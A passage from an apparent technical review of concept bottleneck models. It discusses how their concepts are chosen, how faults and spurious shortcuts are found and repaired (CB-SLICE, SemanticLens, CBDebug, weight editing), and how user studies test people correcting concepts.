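A concept model can also learn from an ordinary classifier, not only from labels. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses such a classifier, called the teacher, to pick a small set of concepts from a large sparse autoencoder. In each round, the method finds the pictures on which the concept model differs most from the teacher. It then looks for regions that influence the teacher but not the concept model, and adds whichever concept in those regions best accounts for the remaining difference.

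The resulting models nearly matched or exceeded their teachers' accuracy on six image collections, and on five of those they used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on the whole autoencoder. The method can also stop early on easy pictures. It reached 90% confidence that a photograph showed a gorilla after two concepts, but needed 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

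Stammer and colleagues warn that the method selects concepts by how well they agree with the teacher rather than by whether they are correct, so it will pass on a shortcut the teacher relies on. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier has learned to associate rulers with cancer because doctors often place them next to suspicious moles. A concept model without a ruler concept would differ from the teacher on photographs with rulers, so the method would add that concept. Training on the true labels in the final step wouldn't remove it, because rulers do predict cancer in the training data.

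The results on text show how much the teacher matters. On sentences from medical abstracts, the concept model reached 43.8% accuracy with one weak teacher, while a linear classifier on all the active features reached 70.9%. The concept model was still about 16 points more accurate than its teacher, so it didn't copy all of its teacher's mistakes.

The researchers expect a short list of concepts to make shortcuts easier to notice. That is plausible for the ruler if its concept gets the right name. But if the autoencoder combines rulers and dark moles in one feature, and a program names it "dark mole", a dermatologist would approve it. The researchers' experiments measure accuracy, the number of concepts and how consistent each one is, but not whether people find the shortcuts.

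### Adding the right phrase to a caption

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of scores with ordinary text. A multimodal model writes several captions for each picture, and a program deletes the names of categories and broader groups from them. A separate text classifier then predicts the category from the captions alone. It identified 76.9% of the birds in CUB.

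Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free because the classifier never receives the picture or any hidden numbers, so a concept score such as 0.7 can't secretly encode other information. But even if the word "crow" is deleted from the captions, the model that writes them may have recognised the species first, as the bird models did, and mentioned black legs that the photograph doesn't show.

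To find the concepts that matter, the researchers deleted phrases from the captions and measured how much the score for the correct category fell. To test whether these concepts affect predictions, they took the 20 categories with the most errors in each collection, added the top-ranked phrase for the correct category to every caption, and ran the classifier again.

| Collection | Original captions | With the added phrase |
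|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

The researchers present these gains of 12 to 14 points as evidence that the explanations are faithful. The gains show that the classifier responds to the phrases in the expected direction. However, the method ranked each phrase highly because the classifier treats it as evidence for that category, and the researchers used the correct category to choose which phrase to add. Adding the phrase therefore pushes the classifier toward the correct answer, whether or not the phrase describes the picture. Copying stored species lists into a bird model has the same flaw. Even with this help, the classifier got 44.5% of these birds wrong.

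The reported comparison has no control phrases. Adding the top phrase of a wrong category would show how easily a false statement can change a correct prediction, and adding an unrelated phrase would show how much extra text alone affects the prediction. Measuring the value of real corrections would require someone who can see the photograph but doesn't know the species to correct the caption.

Cagliyan and colleagues also replaced VLG-CBM's concept list with their own phrases, and accuracy on birds at an NEC of 5 rose from 75.8% to 76.3%. They take this to suggest that their concepts capture what matters for the decision. But they kept the rest of VLG-CBM's procedure, which De Santis and colleagues had found works almost as well with meaningless concepts such as "bird pizza".

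## Finding and repairing faults concept by concept

Correcting a concept score repairs one prediction, and the same fault returns with the next example that triggers it. A developer who wants to repair the model itself first has to notice that a particular group of examples keeps going wrong, which a good average accuracy can hide. Waterbirds, a standard test collection for this problem, shows birds that researchers pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, give the number of training images in each group:

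| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 |
| Landbird on water | 184 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 |

A model that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but get all 240 birds in unusual places wrong. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which would be 0% here.

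Other collections contain similar misleading correlations. MetaShift contains everyday photographs sorted by context, and a common task is to tell cats, which mostly appear indoors, from dogs, which mostly appear outdoors. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is correlated with sex. The skin-lesion photographs in ISIC contain rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles from the examination. Worst-group accuracy can confirm a suspected fault but can't reveal an unsuspected one, because a person first has to sort the test images into groups.

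### Grouping mistakes by their concepts

An *error slice* is a describable group of examples on which a model errs unusually often. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, search for such slices without knowing the groups in advance. Their method takes a trained concept bottleneck model and the validation examples that it gets wrong, and proceeds as follows:

1. Find the concepts that most affect the wrong answers. For each mistake, the program sets one concept's score to 0 and then to 1, and measures how far the predicted answer shifts each time. It averages these shifts over all mistakes with the same true class and keeps the top concepts, ten per class in one experiment.
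2. Group the mistakes by their scores on those concepts. A statistical model called a Gaussian mixture gives each mistake a probability of belonging to each group. Extra training terms favour groups whose members share both the true concept values and the predicted ones.
3. Describe each group. The program again sets each concept to 0 and 1, but now measures how much this changes an example's membership of the group. The concepts with the largest effect become the group's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted.

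In the first step, the two shifts do not count equally. If p is the model's score for the concept, then

expected change = (1 − p) × shift when set to 0 + p × shift when set to 1

Suppose the model gives "lake" a score of 0.99 for a bird that isn't on a lake. Setting the score to 0 might change the answer, but that change counts for only 1% of the total. A concept that the model gets confidently wrong can therefore rank low. The validation data include the true concept values, so a simpler rule would be to insert the true value and see whether the answer improves.

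The method can return more slices than a developer has time to read, so the researchers also rank them. A slice ranks highly if the model gives its members the same wrong answer and their concept scores follow a similar pattern. Very small slices lose points.

Konforti and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a set of paired handwritten digits that the model had to add. They knew which groups the models were likely to get wrong. For example, they had coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, so pairs of ones that weren't red were rare.

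The table compares CB-SLICE with three earlier methods on sequentially trained models. Domino groups images by their CLIP embeddings, GEORGE groups them by the model's internal values, and HiBug2 tests combinations of properties it has named beforehand. For each known group, the first number is the share of the ten most typical members of the best-matching slice that belong to the group. The second is the same share for the whole slice.

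| Collection | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| MetaShift | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Digit pairs | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 |

Two other baselines, Spotlight and the simple clustering method k-means, never scored above 0.21 on these models.

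Some of this lead probably comes from looking only at mistakes, as Konforti and colleagues themselves suggest. About 5% of Waterbirds images show a bird in an unusual place, but such images presumably make up a much larger share of the mistakes, so almost any way of grouping the mistakes would start with an advantage. Running k-means on the mistakes alone would show how much the concepts add. The concept lists also included the known causes, such as the backgrounds and the red colour, whereas on a real problem nobody can be sure that the cause is on the list.

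Other slices matched no known group, and the researchers could judge them only by inspection. In one, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly scoring them as "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, rising to nearly 100% when the background is a lake. The model correctly classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone doesn't explain these mistakes.

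However, the bird concepts are again labeled for whole species, so a wrong score for "medium size" may only mean that the model mistook the bird for another species, not that it misjudged the bird's size.

In other slices, the model scored every keyword correctly but got the answer wrong. For instance, it recognised both digits in a pair of ones but gave the wrong sum when the pair wasn't red. On CelebA, where the task was to predict a person's sex, it misclassified men with blond hair and no "big nose", a combination found in about 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women. These slices are counterexamples to Konforti and colleagues' premise that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions.

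The distinction helps a developer choose a repair. In another slice, the model misclassified some threes as twos, which a developer could fix by retraining the concept predictor on more threes of that kind. For the uncoloured pairs of ones, the label predictor needs more examples instead.

### An earlier tool for text

Yuan, Vig and Rajani (2022), in *iSEA*, built a comparable tool for text classifiers. It groups documents by a word they contain, such as "delicious" in reviews, or by a general property such as length. Users can also define a concept as a list of related words, such as "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy".

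To find groups with many errors, the tool trains a second model to predict which documents the classifier gets wrong, and keeps the words that help predict these errors, usually fewer than 500. It then calculates the error rate for documents containing each word or combination of words. It reports a group only if it covers at least 5% of the data, has a higher error rate than the data as a whole, and passes a statistical test. Yuan and colleagues limit each description to two conditions. They don't allow negative conditions, because a group such as "documents without the word blue" rarely suggests a repair.

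When a group is defined by a word such as "delicious", it is clear which documents belong to it, but the classifier may not use the word at all. The tool therefore also estimates how strongly the word influenced each prediction, so that users can tell whether it affected the result or just happened to be in the document. Users can also test groups they define themselves. Yuan and colleagues evaluated the tool with two worked examples and interviews with three experts, so how much it speeds up debugging is an open question.

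### Sorting the parts of a melanoma detector

Many faulty models have no concept layer to search. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examine the neurons of an ordinary network, the units that each compute one internal value. For every neuron, their program collects about 30 images that activate it strongly and crops them to the relevant area. It converts the crops into embeddings with a model like CLIP and averages the embeddings. A user can then compare the average with the embedding of any phrase.

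A person writes two lists of phrases, one of valid concepts for the task and one of known spurious ones. For each list, the program takes a neuron's similarity to the closest phrase and subtracts its similarity to an empty phrase as a baseline. Ideally, a neuron scores above zero only on the valid list, and a positive score on the spurious list is a warning. A neuron that matches neither list counts as *unexpected*, and a person has to look at the images associated with it. The program also estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given answer, so people can inspect the most influential ones first.

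In a standard ImageNet network, three neurons that contributed to the prediction "ox" unexpectedly responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. Many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures without an ox. Pictures with only a palm tree, a cart or an Indian person seldom misled the network, but "ox" was among its top five predictions for more than half of the pictures with all three.

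The medical example is a network that separates melanoma from other skin lesions. The valid list followed the rule dermatologists teach for spotting melanoma by asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution, and included phrases such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil". The network had neurons for several of these. It also had neurons for red skin and blue plasters, which pushed the prediction strongly towards "not melanoma", and for rulers, which pushed it slightly towards "melanoma".

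Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they deleted the 40 of 512 neurons in one layer that they had linked to these artefacts. In the second, they retrained the network after removing the affected photographs and pasting artificial artefacts onto others at random, so that artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photographs, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

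In a harder test, the researchers added artefacts to clean photographs. When they tinted the skin red, the accuracy of the network with deleted neurons still fell by more than 20% on lesions that weren't melanoma. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive. Other neurons evidently carried the information too, even though the 40 were the ones whose images people could recognise.

### Retraining one stage for a new scanner

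Retraining takes less work when a developer can limit it to the faulty stage. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system built at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyses OCT scans, which use near-infrared light to make a three-dimensional picture of the retina. The first network labels every point of the scan as one of 15 kinds of tissue, disease feature or imaging artefact. The second takes only the resulting map as input and recommends urgent referral, semi-urgent referral, routine referral or observation.

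The map is more detailed than a list of concept scores, but it serves the same purpose, because a doctor can look at it and see where the system found fluid. Using the map did not reduce accuracy. The system gave the wrong recommendation for 5.5% of 997 patients, the same rate as a single network that went straight from scan to referral. The two best of eight experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong from the scans alone.

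On scans from another manufacturer's device, the error rate rose to 46.6%. The maps showed that the first network had labeled the unfamiliar texture as extra layers of the retina. Five separately trained copies of that network produced very different maps.

De Fauw and colleagues obtained 152 scans from the new device, with the tissues marked by hand on 527 slices. They retrained the first network on the old and new scans together and left the second network unchanged. The system then made 4 wrong recommendations for 116 patients, an error rate of 3.4%. Five retina specialists, who could also see photographs of the eye and clinical notes, made between 2 and 4 errors on the same patients. On 61 scans from a third device, adding six marked scans to the training set reduced the number of errors from about ten to six (16.4% to 9.8%).

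The repair required no new referral decisions, whereas the original training had used 14,884 scans with known outcomes. It worked because a new scanner changes how fluid looks but not what a doctor should do about it. The result is also indirect evidence that the second network relies on the tissues. If it had relied on quirks of the first scanner's maps, it would probably have done worse on maps from another device.

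The same repair wouldn't help with Waterbirds, because the fault is in the label predictor. It uses a lake as evidence about the bird, even if the concept predictor recognises the lake correctly.

### Setting a weight to zero

When the label predictor is a weighted sum, the simplest repair is to set the unwanted concept's weight to zero. An invented model shows what can go wrong. It answers "waterbird" when this total is above zero:

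2.0 × lake + 1.0 × sandy shore + 0.5 × webbed feet − 0.8

The developer deletes "lake". The developer could also multiply the remaining weights by about 2.3 so that they add up to the original 3.5.

| Bird | Original | "Lake" deleted | Deleted and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on an open lake | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Duck in a wood | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Sparrow on a lake shore | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

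After the deletion, the model still mistakes the sparrow for a waterbird because much of the deleted concept's information remains in the sandy shore, which usually means water is nearby. The model also stops recognising the duck on the lake, since it had relied on the lake and learned only a small weight for webbed feet. Rescaling corrects the predictions for both ducks but makes the model more certain that the sparrow is a waterbird.

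Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested both edits on their post-hoc models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. They built ten tasks from MetaShift in which one category always appeared with something else during training and without it during testing. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog. The researchers knew which concept was misleading the model and deleted its weight only for the affected category.

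| | Concepts only | With a second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Weight deleted | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Deleted and rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Retrained on test-like images | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion alone helped little, but rescaling brought nearly half the gain of retraining on images like those in the test. The edits need no images, which matters when, for example, a hospital can't share its data. They helped less when the model also had the second predictor, which uses the whole embedding and may therefore keep information about the dog.

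Thirty machine-learning practitioners and researchers also chose concepts to delete, without being told which one was at fault. For each of nine tasks, they saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected category and deleted those that made no sense to them. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts and took 34 seconds per task. Accuracy on the affected category rose from 62.0% to 71.9%, while deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. A program that used the test images to choose the best deletions reached 74.0%. All 30 participants improved the models on average, but only eight improved them on every task.

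These figures cover only the category with the fault. If an edit makes a model predict "keyboard" more readily, the model will recognize more keyboards but may also mistake other things for keyboards, so a developer should check the other categories before adopting the edit.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Ordinary retraining after a deletion can replace one spurious concept with another. In the invented model, the sandy shore would predict waterbirds almost as well as the lake did, so retraining on the same images would increase the shore's weight. Enouen and Galhotra saw this happen on Waterbirds. After users removed concepts such as "beach" and "sea", the retrained model relied on "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds.

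Their method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the removed concepts no longer predict the answer. It works in five steps:

1. A person looks through the model's concepts and removes the spurious ones.
2. The program records the removed concepts' scores for every training image. These scores show roughly which images contain a lake or a beach, so nobody has to label them.
3. It gives more weight to images that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land.
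4. It alters many of the images that follow the pattern. A waterbird on water might have a picture of bamboo blended into it, with the label unchanged.
5. It retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

To calculate the weights, the program makes a copy of the data in which it shuffles the answers, so that they have no connection with the removed concepts. It then trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs of answer and concept scores from real ones. If this classifier gives a pair a probability η of being shuffled, the image's weight is

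u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird with a low "lake" score is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data, so η is close to 1 and the weight is large.

The group sizes in Waterbirds allow a check of how well this works. If bird and background were unrelated, there would be about 825 waterbirds on land instead of 56, so each of the 56 should get a weight of about 14.7. Enouen and Galhotra report an average weight of 7.1 for one user's session. The reported weights raise the weighted share of waterbirds that are on land from 5% to about 39%, which weakens the link between lakes and waterbirds, but removing it would require 74%. The remaining link is one reason to alter images as well, and another is that training can become unstable when a few images have very large weights.

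This makes the sandy shore less useful along with the lake, because the two occur together. Training is then more likely to increase the weight on webbed feet.

### How much CBDebug improves the worst group

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on PIP-Net and the post-hoc model. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts, each represented by a set of similar image patches, and CBDebug retrains the whole network. The post-hoc model had roughly 10 to 30 concepts with written names, and CBDebug retrains only its final weights. Six computer science graduate students chose the concepts to remove.

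The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes two methods that use no concepts. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples a first model got wrong, and Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model and emphasises the examples this model handles poorly. The researchers ran both only with PIP-Net.

| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
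|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% | 51.9% | – | – |
| Learning from Failure | 75.4% | 56.0% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing concepts without retraining helped PIP-Net slightly and badly damaged the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc models, having fewer concepts, had relied on the background rather than the relevant concepts. ProtoPDebug, an earlier method that penalises PIP-Net for responding to patches users have rejected, barely changed performance on the worst group.

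CBDebug did best in every column. It beat Learning from Failure by 4.0 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift, but its results varied by about that much or more from session to session. It is therefore plausible, but not yet well established, that asking people about concepts works better than a method without human feedback. On the post-hoc Waterbirds models, the gain was much larger, at 26 points, but the standard deviation was 16 points.

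Two students who examined the same PIP-Net model agreed on 97.9% of their judgements for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. For the post-hoc models, they agreed on only 51.4% and 44.8%. Image patches may be easier to judge than words, since a patch of bamboo is plainly not part of a bird.

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5-turbo choose the concepts for the post-hoc models. They told it to reject anything that wasn't a physical attribute of the object and might be associated with the answer only by accident. The results for ISIC are AUC values because its seven artefacts can combine into 128 groups.

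| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | ISIC (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 0.39 |
| Concepts removed | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 0.42 |
| Removed, ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 0.38 |
| CBDebug, weights only | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 0.53 |
| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 0.58 |

On Waterbirds and MetaShift, the language model's choices worked about as well as the students'. The instructions suit these datasets, where the misleading cues are in the background. They would not help it catch a fault like the one with "medium size", because size is a physical attribute of a bird.

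The CelebA task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Worst-group accuracy rose by 42.6 points, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%, so a developer would have to accept more mistakes overall to spread them more fairly across groups. On ISIC, the original model ranked lesions worse than chance. CBDebug raised its performance to slightly above chance, still far too low for diagnosis.

### When the fault has no name, or the wrong one

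A person can only remove a concept that appears on the list. For the MetaShift and Waterbirds experiments, Enouen and Galhotra deliberately included suspicious concepts such as "beach" and "bookcase". The ISIC list contained texture words and eight dermatological signs, but no entry for a ruler. A ruler's influence would have to pass through a concept like "lined" or "irregular streaks", and a dermatologist would have good reason to keep the latter. This may partly explain why the repair achieved so little on ISIC. SemanticLens works better with an incomplete list because it sets aside the neurons that match no phrase, though somebody still has to recognise what those neurons' images have in common.

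Wrong names are harder to notice. The MetaShift model's five most important concepts for dogs included both "wide muzzle" and "narrow muzzle", before and after the repair. On CelebA, the repaired model used both "less visible roots" and "more visible roots" as evidence of blond hair, and "granite" and "mirror" as evidence of dark hair. These scores clearly don't measure what they are named for. CBDebug had removed "male face" and "female face", as intended, but because the remaining names are unreliable, a reader can't rule out that "mirror" now carries some of the same information.

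A wrong name can also misdirect the repair. CBDebug uses the removed concepts' scores to find the images that need more weight. If the "beach" score actually responds to gulls, removing "beach" will cause CBDebug to reweight the images to make gulls useless as evidence of waterbirds. The decision to remove "beach" was reasonable, and the remaining concepts may look sensible, so a drop in accuracy on gulls might be the only sign of the mistake.

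In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation of a fault is useful for debugging only if a test could prove it wrong. They find that many explanations of network components don't meet this standard. Changing a component may affect several behaviours, or it may have the expected effect on one input but not on a similar one. Sometimes several components seem to control the same behaviour, and nothing shows which is the real cause. Similarly, the melanoma detector remained sensitive to red skin after the researchers deleted the neurons that seemed responsible.

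Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about concept bottleneck models. However, the expert edits to the knee model's predictions that they cite as a success were simulated and didn't repair the model. The retinal system is a better example. De Fauw and colleagues located the fault in the first stage and predicted that retraining this stage would be enough, and the results from 116 patients could have proved them wrong.

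An example from Lee and colleagues shows why a neuron's name can be hard to test. Suppose a translation model has a neuron that makes it choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish, and that in the training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, which would be a bias, or men, which would be correct grammar. Both names fit every training sentence, so a developer needs sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't to decide between them.

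The "medium size" fault needs the same kind of test, using photographs of medium-sized landbirds at a lake. Konforti and colleagues found no such photographs in their data, so a developer would have to collect them or make them by pasting landbirds onto lake backgrounds.

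## Whether people decide better when they can see and correct concepts

In most experiments on correcting concepts, including those on knees and birds, a program replaces the model's scores with stored correct answers. These experiments leave out people's mistakes, the time people need to check each concept, and the risk that they accept a wrong answer because the concepts shown with it look plausible. A fairer test has people make the decisions and compares those who can see and correct concepts with those who see only the model's answer and those who get no help.

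### Fraudulent emails and two kinds of sparrow

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran this test twice in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether a photograph showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The researchers expected the email task to be familiar but its concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", to be open to interpretation. They expected few participants to know the sparrows, but concepts such as "striped chest" were easy to see.

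The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the model's answer, and the third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth saw the same display as the third and could switch any concept on or off, which made the model recompute its answer. Everyone classified ten items without feedback. The model was right about eight of them, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 80%.

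| Help | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and correctable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no significant difference between them. In the sparrow study, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group, but they didn't do significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. With all participants included, neither study shows that concepts improve accuracy more than the answer alone.

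Concepts should be most useful when the model is wrong. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. For sparrows, though, the reported averages imply that unaided people correctly classified roughly 69% of the birds the model got wrong, compared with about 50% for people who saw fixed concepts and 60% for people who could correct them. None of these differences was significant, and each person saw only two such birds, but they are what one would expect if a plausible list of concepts made a wrong answer more convincing.

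### The people who never clicked

Participants changed concepts more often when the model had got them wrong. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. In the email study, the figures were 22% and 9%. But in each study, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the sparrow results, accuracy with correctable concepts rose to 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, where the usual threshold is 0.05). This is the paper's main evidence that correcting concepts helps people more than seeing only the answer, but the comparison is uneven because it removes the least engaged people from one group and keeps them in the other.

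The researchers acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole effect, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. It did move the email result in the same direction, raising the odds of a right answer from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the unaided group. A study that required everyone in one group to check the concepts would give a clearer answer.

The sparrow study also lost 38% of its recruits, mostly because they failed attention checks. Two-thirds of those failures were in the unaided group. The researchers had to stop assigning people at random after the first 400, although the results for those 400 alone were similar.

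In other ways the set-up favoured concepts. The task had only six concepts and two possible answers, and the researchers chose sparrow photographs in which every concept was visible. The emails were harder. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on only 74% for the emails, compared with 90% for the sparrows, so a correction was often a matter of opinion. The model's detector for requests to open an attachment also found only 7% of the test emails that contained one.

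Wrong concepts may lead people to reject a model's correct answers. Among participants who saw sparrow concepts but could not correct them, each wrongly detected concept lowered the odds of a correct classification by an estimated 28% on birds the model had classified correctly. Participants who could correct the concepts showed no such drop. The analysis was exploratory, and only the difference between the two groups was significant.

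### Doctors and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* tested concept corrections with 12 doctors who had expertise in dermatology. Each diagnosed ten photographs of skin lesions with help from a model that classified about 70% of them correctly. The doctors could use sliders to change the model's concept scores, and seven did. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the other five. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful effect, and no group worked without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped.

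On images where the doctors changed no concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer 81.8% of the time. When they changed some, they agreed 65.6% of the time, which is closer to the model's real accuracy. The researchers conclude that making corrections helped the doctors trust the model about as much as its accuracy warranted. But the doctors may have changed concepts because they already disagreed with the model.

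The same researchers had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play Blackjack with advice from a model whose concepts included the total of the player's cards. Seeing the concepts raised the share of correct moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a deliberately worse one. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain. Each group had only 13 people, and the sliders allowed intermediate values for facts that were either true or false, which may have confused some players.

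The paper also describes an earlier study with a much better result. People edited the concepts in a system that recommends documents, and its recommendations became 20% to 47% more accurate. This may be an easier case, because readers know their own interests best, whereas a doctor can be wrong about a lesion.

Another medical study shows how a display can create undue trust. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gave 28 healthcare professionals breast cancer cases with AI advice. When the system displayed high confidence, they trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses. Low confidence made them slower and more cautious. The study didn't test concept scores, but a high score such as "irregular border: 0.97" could plausibly have a similar effect.

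Asking doctors whether they trust a system is a poor way to find out whether they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reviews earlier work in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway. It also describes a more positive study, in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with ones based on typical examples.

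Many evaluations still rely on ratings. For *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025), three dermatologists filled in questionnaires about six of the system's reports and judged its output clinically relevant. Their ratings don't show that they would diagnose more melanomas with the system. Ratings can also be hard to predict. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often explained a diagnosis by ruling out others, but experts gave low scores to system explanations that did the same.

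### Correcting the classifier instead of one prediction

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) let people correct the classifier itself. They gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages into "hockey" and "baseball". The program started with five labelled messages in each folder and 1,185 unlabelled ones. It classified each message by how often its words had occurred in each folder and how many messages each folder held.

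Forty participants used a version called EluciDebug, which showed the words and folder sizes behind each prediction. They could add words, remove them, or drag a bar to give a word more weight towards one sport. Raising the bar for "Stanley" under hockey had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word to the hockey folder. The other 37 participants saw no explanations and could only label messages.

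Afterwards, everyone read 12 short messages about swimming or tennis and explained how the classifier would sort them. A researcher who didn't know which version each participant had used scored each reason out of two points. The EluciDebug group averaged 15.8 out of 24, 52% higher than the other group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Neither group understood the role of folder size well, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

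However, the EluciDebug group could see a list of the classifier's important words during this test, so some of their lead may come from looking words up rather than from understanding the classifier better.

The claim that corrections were up to twice as efficient is based on a different measure. Kulesza and colleagues divided each classifier's improvement in F1 by the number of labels and word edits the participant made. F1 rose by 0.34 percentage points per action with EluciDebug and by 0.16 without it. People who do less tend to score higher on this measure, because the first improvements are usually the easiest. But the researchers also compared the groups after equal numbers of actions, and the group without explanations was never ahead.

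The final classifiers had an average F1 of 0.85 in the EluciDebug group and 0.77 in the group without explanations. Both groups' classifiers started with only ten words, and those in the group without explanations never used more. When the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, the group without explanations did better, with 0.94 compared with 0.87 for EluciDebug. People in that group had labelled 182 messages on average, while those using EluciDebug had labelled 47. Explaining corrections therefore helped most when labels were scarce, and less when people could label a message in a few seconds.

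### How many concepts are worth checking

In their robot experiments, Skirzyński and colleagues measured how much a limited number of corrections improves accuracy. Corrections came from the true values, from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time, or from a language model given the picture. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck model with the proper concept list. A direct network reached 88%.

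| Concepts corrected | True values | 80% expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Up to 1 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Up to 3 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

One well-chosen correction gave nearly all of the benefit. With the simulated expert, further corrections reduced accuracy and left the model less accurate than the direct network. An expert who is right 80% of the time can improve a score that the model gets right half the time, but will usually worsen one that it gets right 95% of the time.

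Checking also takes time, even if every correction is right. In another experiment, the model decided whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. It passed boards to a person when it was too uncertain to meet a target of 99% accuracy. The researchers counted the saving as follows:

work saved = share of boards the model decides − average share of concepts a person checks

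On blurry images, the model decided 58.8% of the boards without help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each uncertain board, it decided 70.6%, and the work saved was 66.6%. Checking all the concepts raised the share of decided boards to 88.5%, but the work saved stayed at 66.6% because the additional checks took as much work as they saved.

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of checks by putting the concepts in a fixed order. Each new concept should be as informative as possible about the answer and overlap as little as possible with those before it. They train one label predictor on the first 8 concepts, another on the first 16, and so on, so that a person can stop checking early. In bird classification, correcting the first 32 of 112 concepts gave 98.5% accuracy, although the corrections again came from stored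 labels.

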